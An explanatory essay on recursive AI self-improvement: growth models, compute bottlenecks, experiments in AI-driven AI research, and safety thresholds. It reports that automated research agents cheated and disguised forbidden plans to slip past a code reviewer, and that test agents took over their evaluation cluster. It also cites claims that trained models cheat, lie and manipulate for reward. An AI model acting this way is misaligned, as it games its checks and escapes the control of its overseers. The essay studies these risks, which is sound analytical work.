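Implementing a research idea mostly means writing and running code. Choosing problems, a skill researchers call taste, is harder to learn because a researcher may not know for months whether an idea was worth pursuing. If AI systems lack taste, people still have to choose the problems, and progress is limited by how quickly they can do so.

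Testing whether a change makes a model answer faster might take minutes, while testing whether a new network design is better may require training a large model. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could produce a burst of progress that then stalls. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one, training will still cost at least half as much as before, even if the cost of that process falls to almost nothing. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that runs at 50% of a chip's potential speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

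Self-improvement also requires computing power, and an AI system can't make more chips just by writing better software. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. An AI system could earn money to buy more chips, but factories and data centres take years to build, so most of the debate concerns a "software intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware.

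Self-improvement requires gains that carry over. A harness that compensates for one model's weaknesses may be useless to the next. There is also evidence that many past improvements in training methods helped large training runs much more than small ones. If better methods help only with more compute, a laboratory with a fixed supply could keep inventing them and get little benefit.

### Self-improvement before AGI

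Almost all of this work consists of text, code and numbers. A researcher may look at a graph of falling error during training, but the graph is drawn from a list of numbers that an AI could read instead. Strong vision may therefore be unnecessary, except for research on image and video models, where someone has to judge the output. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies have more data about their own work than about anyone else's.

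Cunningham and colleagues formalize this by separating narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy needs. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic progress includes only the narrow abilities. A system could therefore keep improving at AI research while remaining poor at nursing, running a company or following a film, and it would fail most definitions of AGI.

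Such a system might still lead to AGI. For example, it might discover how a model can learn from a few experiences and keep the knowledge in its weights, which would supply much of the memory that GPT-5 lacked. But it might get better only at what its own tests measure. Broad ability also matters indirectly, because revenue from a system that does useful work for customers can pay for more chips.

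AGI could also arrive without self-improvement, and even a system that matched the best AI researchers might lack the compute to improve itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that self-amplifying progress begins when a system's contribution to research outweighs the rising difficulty of further progress, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. Listing self-improvement last among the four premises is therefore a little misleading, because a system could satisfy that premise without human-level vision.

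### A model of the feedback loop

Most formal models adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Let A be the quality of AI software, often measured by how little compute it needs to do a given job, and let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

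Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, progress continues but slows down.

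For example, suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months. With λ = 1.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%, so the next one takes about 13% less time. The second doubling takes 10.4 months and the tenth takes 3.4. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, so the second takes 13.8 months and the tenth takes 42. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take just under 6 years in the first case and about 20 in the second. Yet the second doublings differ by less than four months, so it could be hard to tell the two cases apart early on.

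A λ of 1.2 exceeds the usual limit of 1, but λ = 1 with β = 0.8 gives exactly the same doubling times. Researchers often combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite quality after about 7.7 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and shows that the result depends partly on treating improvement as continuous. Real systems improve in steps, and Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation takes at least that long, only a finite number fit into any fixed period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity by a fixed date. Developers may be able to shorten the generation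 time by repeatedly improving an existing model, though probably not to almost nothing.

Ord also objects that a model of this kind describes an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour, rather than in intelligence. It shows how a laboratory could get many more researchers of the same quality. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Ord says the model may still be useful as a lower bound, since systems that could make themselves more efficient could also work on making themselves smarter.

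### The compute objection

In the simple model, research effort grows as fast as the number of AI researchers. But AI research is largely experimental, so if the number of researchers grows faster than the supply of computing power, they will spend more of their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour L and compute C have equal weight, research output is

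output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. If compute stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 10, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Unlimited labour raises it only to 2. The same arithmetic applies to a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on running experiments, which would still need half its original time if the thinking were instant.

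The table shows how many times faster research gets as labour increases and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Any elasticity below 1 eventually puts a ceiling on research effort. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress must slow once effort nears that ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, an explosion would end almost as soon as it began, while at 0.83 research could become many times faster before slowing.

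Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls compute bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to such an explosion but doesn't find the objection convincing. Epoch AI had used an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, estimated from American manufacturing, which implies a maximum speed-up of five or six times. Forethought replies that such estimates describe adding more workers, usually up to about twice as many, and don't cover workers who are also smarter and faster. Researchers can also change how they work when labour is abundant, for instance by designing experiments more carefully or stopping unpromising ones early. Forethought considers a maximum speed-up below ten times implausible and thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1.

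A further reply is that software improvements allow more experiments on the same computers. If training a model of a given quality takes half as much compute, a laboratory can train twice as many of them. This helps only if small experiments show what will work in the largest models. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the biggest training runs, the number they can run stays about the same, because laboratories also use the efficiency gains to train better models in the biggest runs, which still take as much compute as before.

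Forethought points out that over the previous decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, but software progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence that progress doesn't require such experiments in fixed proportion to other inputs. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew rapidly and could have made up for some of the loss.

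Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If laboratories respond to cheaper compute by using much more of it per person, compute and labour are probably easy to substitute for each other. The estimate was 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck. When they instead assumed that what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

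The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That fits poorly with the estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the error could distort both results, especially the one based on near-frontier experiments.

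### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Tadepalli, for example, estimates that the efficiency of running AI models rises about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. That gives an r of 1.07, so doubling the total research input makes the software about 2.1 times as efficient.

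Tadepalli compares this with work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Ho and Whitfill, who wrote for Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
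| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below it. Chan and colleagues, who read the evidence as pointing to rapid progress, calculate that if AI did all the research, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

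Ho and Whitfill are more cautious about their own numbers. Some of their estimates measure research effort by the number of published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. The estimates also leave out compute. If about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, a common assumption, then doubling labour alone raises research effort by only about 26%. That divides the effective value of r by three, so the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the other central values also fall below 1. An explosion could therefore fail even without a hard ceiling. Forethought's argument about cheaper experiments would reverse some of this reduction, so the dispute again depends on whether small experiments are good enough.

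Tadepalli's model also requires the share of research that still needs people to shrink fast enough, because systems that only become more efficient will eventually wait for people to do the tasks they can't. Tadepalli estimates how fast that share is shrinking from the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems complete in half of their attempts. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The resulting returns are 3.45, well above the required 1, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle.

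When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. That share is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are partly a matter of judgement and the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. A realistic figure would probably be lower. The result also depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest progress and in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

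Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With an r of 1, they calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required them to become more than nine times as productive over the same period.

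Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising. Forecasts of what happens after that vary with the definition of an intelligence explosion. Forethought gave a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year from software alone. Its later paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists François Chollet among the critics who expect fundamental constraints or diminishing returns to prevent an explosion.

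Better data could settle some of this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting with a much cheaper survey, asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

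## Evidence that AI systems can improve AI systems

The models of an intelligence explosion start with AI systems that do all of AI research. In experiments published so far, AI systems have done only parts of it. Some have rewritten a harness, and the most advanced have invented and tested ways to train other models.

### A coding agent that edits itself

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for today's agents. Even an apparently helpful change, such as adding a tool for testing code, could confuse a model that is used to working differently. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced proof with testing.

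Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model in a simple harness that can run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

1. A selection program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high test scores and few offspring.
2. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
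4. The new agent takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents turned out to be useful, because two ancestors of the best final agent had scored lower than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored higher, at 38%, on the 50 Polyglot problems used during the search, so choosing the highest of many noisy scores had exaggerated the gain. The SWE-bench figure may be a little high for the same reason. The changes were fairly ordinary. The agent learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, and to try several solutions and have a model choose among them.

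In one comparison, progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the modifications, but continued when improved agents made them. Getting better at coding had apparently made the agents better at improving agents, which recursive self-improvement requires.

The gains also carried over to other models, though their size varied a lot. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had never used, the original harness solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23% to 33%.

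The model's weights stayed the same, and the agents couldn't change the selection program. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, that lets agents also edit the procedure for modifying agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by all its descendants, since an agent that codes well may have descendants that don't. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem. These successors mostly improve the search or the harness, so the fixed weights still limit them.

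### Programs that make training cheaper

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can improve the programs used to train models. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the altered programs. If the goal is faster matrix multiplication, for instance, the evaluator could reject any program that gives a wrong answer and time the rest.

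*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve has worked on matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing in a neural network, as well as on scheduling jobs in data centres and designing circuits. AlphaEvolve also cut the training time of language models by 1%, which is a small step towards recursive self-improvement because it runs on language models itself. A 1% saving is valuable when training is so expensive, but ten successive savings of that size would reduce training time by less than 10%.

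People also do more of the work than the description of the loop suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out what to ask for and how to score the results. Often they discovered a constraint only after the experiments had begun. Because the search optimizes whatever the evaluator measures, a program that breaks an unstated rule can easily get the highest score.

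Other developers have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The basic method therefore works without Google's private software, though it still needs a good evaluator.

Newer models can also manage the training of another model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. This is substantial research, but still far short of Mythos 5 training its own successor.

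### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do more of the research process. The agents had to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. These included deception, unsupported claims, revealing private information, and sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user.

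For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks. The agents shared their findings and tried again. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmark questions, and the researchers disqualified any method that significantly reduced general ability.

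The agents reduced all ten failures. For each, the highest-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it. On three of the failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and preserved general ability.

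This comparison favored the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas while the people couldn't, and because their winning method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A better comparison is between agents that started from a human idea and agents that chose their own direction, since both groups could keep experimenting. The two groups did about equally well in 30 runs each, which suggests that the agents didn't need help to find a promising method once somebody had defined the failure and the tests.

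The agents weren't especially original. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier research. The researchers also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, usually by an agent that resubmitted the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed their code. None of the reported winning methods involved cheating, but the incidents show how a system could raise its scores without improving anything.

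In the experiment closest to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% score may overstate the model's alignment because Sonnet guided its search with the same kind of simulated conversation used to measure the result.

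A weaker model nonetheless helped train a stronger one. But it improved the stronger model's behaviour, not its ability to do research, so the next round wouldn't necessarily be faster. People also chose the ten failures and allowed Sonnet 5 to change only the training data.

### Choosing what to study

Automatic scoring lets a system make up for poor judgement with a large number of attempts. Suppose only 2% of a system's ideas work. If it can test 150 of them, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If each test takes months and it has time for only three, the chance is 6%. A researcher whose ideas work 30% of the time would have a 66% chance with the same three tests. Success in research where ideas can be tested quickly and automatically is therefore weak evidence that a system would succeed where tests are slow.

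Choosing a research problem is also difficult, because even the final result may not show whether the choice was good. A project can succeed at something nobody needed, or fail in a way that reveals why a whole approach won't work. An agent has no obvious score for judging its choice within 30 minutes.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgement by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. An answer counted as correct if it matched the preference of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with them on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

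Fable 5's 60% corresponds to about 55 correct pairs, compared with the 46 expected from guessing. The margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models at other tasks. Almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of chance, so luck could explain their scores. There were too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but there is no sign that research judgement is improving along with mathematics and coding.

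The 77% figure makes the human standard look more reliable than it is. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had them talk through their disagreements, then kept only the preferences the researchers were confident about, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, so the test covers the clearest cases. It also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which project would succeed.

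A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side in *TASTE* had enough time. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. *TasteVal* (2026) sets out a more demanding test, in which 24 experts study a field for 4 to 16 hours before designing experiments. The same coding model runs all the experts' experiments, so programming skill should affect the comparison less.

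Poor judgement can also go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on loosely defined problems could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor AI systems detect. Researchers know to try something else when a model fails a benchmark, but they may stop looking for problems if they are persuaded by a mistaken argument that a new model is safe.

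### Measured and felt speed-ups

AI can speed up research without doing it alone, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

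Staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls, people using the company's best unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. That was double the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

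| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity | about 12 times |
| Code merged per day, spring 2026 compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Researchers' output, inferred from the amount of code | more than 2 times |
| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, METR's report | 1.9 times |
| Growth of benchmark scores, Claude Fable 5.2's system card | 1.88 times |

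The third figure comes from a METR researcher (Kwa, 2026), who assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. If AI agents write longer programs than people would, the amount of code is an inflated measure of the work done.

There is good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. Afterwards they thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with them. Those tools are now badly out of date, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is in late 2026, but it is better evidence of how well people judge their own speed. In May, METR (2026) cited such evidence when it criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk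 report. It also criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

However, the staff estimate and the measured growth could both be roughly right. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only 1.85 times as fast. The unchanged half might be time spent waiting for experiments, the bottleneck central to the compute objection.

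METR's best guess was that using AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. On that estimate, progress would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it has lasted.

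Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that details of the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but readers still have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. At least part of the trend may also have another explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025.

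Benchmark growth is an imperfect measure of research speed. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR thinks Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump in ability could explain the public models' scores. With unreleased internal models included, the scores look more like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion in its system card for Fable 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, with an estimate of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28).

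OpenAI has classified GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This classification is a judgement about what the model can do, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's growth figures.

### Whether any system has closed the loop

No published result shows an AI system completing the whole cycle without people, from choosing a problem to training a more capable model that can repeat the cycle. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists their research, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

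The newest models are getting closer to automating AI research. According to a METR assessment quoted by Mowshowitz, Claude Mythos 5.2 solves a clear majority of a set of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but was uncertain. The tasks had also been selected and described in advance, so they don't test the judgement that TASTE was meant to measure.

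The doubled rate of progress doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself. If AI assistance doubled the speed of research but then never increased it further, progress would stay twice as fast without accelerating. METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

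Vision played no evident part in any of the experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked with code and written logs, and Zhang and colleagues mention computer vision only as a field that similar methods might extend to. AlphaEvolve needs programs and scores, and the automated alignment researchers wrote training methods and read benchmark results. The models used inside Anthropic can process images, but the published evidence doesn't link any of the speed-up to this ability.

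Combining vision, language and reasoning has not so far been enough for AI systems to direct their own improvement. The leading models of late 2026 have all three abilities, but people still decide what the models should try to improve.

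## Which of these concepts matters for safety

Many warnings about AI follow reasoning that grew out of Good's 1965 argument, in which people build AGI, the AGI improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, and people lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. The definition of AGI matters here because a system that meets an undemanding one may be unable to improve itself.

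### The chain from AGI to loss of control

The first two steps require an AGI that is good enough at AI research and gains that continue, but no definition of AGI covers whether the gains continue. A system could outperform every human and still shut down whenever its operators asked. People would lose control only if the system also pursued something they don't want and could stop them from correcting it.

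The table shows how far each definition supports the beginning and the end of the chain.

| Definition of AGI | Could the system do AI research? | Does the definition bear on control? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not necessarily, since most well-educated adults can't | No, it leaves out goals and independence |
| Performance levels (Morris and colleagues) | Probably at the 99th percentile, if AI research is one of the tasks | No, it covers performance only |
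| Learning new tasks (ARC Prize) | Yes, once it has learned how | No |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Probably, with a high enough score | Partly, because it measures success at achieving goals |
| OpenAI's charter | Not necessarily, since research could be among the work it does badly | Partly, because high autonomy means less supervision |
| High-level machine intelligence | Yes, because it covers every task | Partly, because no task would still need a person |

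Someone who starts by assuming a machine equal to a well-educated adult and concludes with loss of control has switched to a more demanding definition of AGI or added premises about the machine's research ability and goals.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback, gives a version of the chain that starts with automated AI research instead of AGI. In this version, self-improvement leads to broad ability and does not require it first. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects AI to begin automating AI research as it has mathematics, and abilities to rise much faster within a year or two. That could soon produce billions of agents better than the best people at almost everything.

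Christiano thinks the way companies train models gives reason to expect a loss of control. Training rewards high scores, and models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50%.

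That figure is a personal judgement, but the problem behind it has already appeared on a small scale. In one incident Christiano discusses, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. The agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to gain power more widely. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control, at least briefly, of systems well short of superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence that they couldn't regain control.

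### Dangerous abilities without AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. Pandemic AI could design and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Cyberwarfare AI could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids, financial systems or defence networks. Self-sustaining AI could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Recursive AI could do all of AI research without human input.

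A system could have some of these abilities and still be far from AGI. Designing a pathogen doesn't require a sense of rhythm or a memory of last week's conversations, so a model with abilities as uneven as GPT-5's might manage it. A system could also score 100% and still be unable to design one, like most well-educated adults. If a law required safety tests only for systems that scored above 90%, a model with GPT-5's total of 57% and an expert's knowledge of virology would be exempt.

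When a rule depends on a definition of AGI, whoever writes the definition gains power, because their choice can trigger or delay regulation, as Aguilera Briones points out. Research on how systems behave and what risks they pose doesn't need the AGI label.

General ability could still serve as a rough warning sign, because bigger training runs tend to improve most abilities together. It would be useful for dangers that nobody knows how to test for. For pathogens and cyberattacks, testing the specific ability directly is more reliable.

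### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

The three leading American developers each have a framework for deciding when a model needs stronger precautions: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three set thresholds for specific abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, so the precautions can apply before a model counts as AGI. The table gives the 2025 wording of their thresholds for automated AI research.

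| Company | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to early 2024, within one year |
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
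| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of any Google team working on AI, at a similar cost |

Anthropic has since revised its policy, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI still uses the "High" level, which it assigned to GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

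These thresholds measure different things. Google DeepMind can give a system a team's work and see whether it can do it. A threshold based on the speed of progress is harder to use, because a company can only forecast an acceleration or notice it after it has begun. Hiring and extra computing power can also speed up progress, so the company has to work out how much of the change came from AI.

That difficulty arose in practice in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which put recent progress at about twice the earlier rate. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had apparently passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The 2025 wording is based on growth in effective training compute from 2018, whereas METR compared benchmark scores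 with those from a period that began in March 2024, so the two don't match exactly. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat.

A company's models can cross an early warning threshold while the danger is still small. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had been less favourable in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research.

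A threshold protects people only if the company acts when a model passes it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz interprets the policy Anthropic adopted in February as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. He thinks the most important parts are regular risk reports, a published safety roadmap, and the power of senior executives, the board and an oversight trust to block big advances. Flexibility has some value when AI abilities change this fast, but it requires outsiders to trust the people who can change the thresholds.

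### General intelligence spread across many systems

Thresholds for a model also rest on the assumption that the dangerous ability will be in one model. The engineer Eric Drexler questioned this in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes a future of Comprehensive AI Services. Each service would do a limited job, such as translating documents, designing chips or training other services. Together they could do almost anything, including develop new services, but no single agent would have all the abilities or an overarching goal of its own.

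In Drexler's account, AI services help engineers build better AI services, so the technology improves recursively even though no system rewrites itself. People can decide which services to build and what each one may do. The classic chain would then be avoidable, because very advanced abilities wouldn't require a superintelligent agent.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) are more worried by a similar prospect. They call it patchwork AGI, meaning general intelligence that first appears in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One coordinates the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income, and a fourth analyses the trends.

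This is the same claim as the one about combining vision, language and reasoning, except that the parts are whole agents. It has the same weakness, because information can be lost when one part passes its output to another. If the third agent passes on only revenue and income, the group will miss a footnote about a lawsuit that could bankrupt the company.

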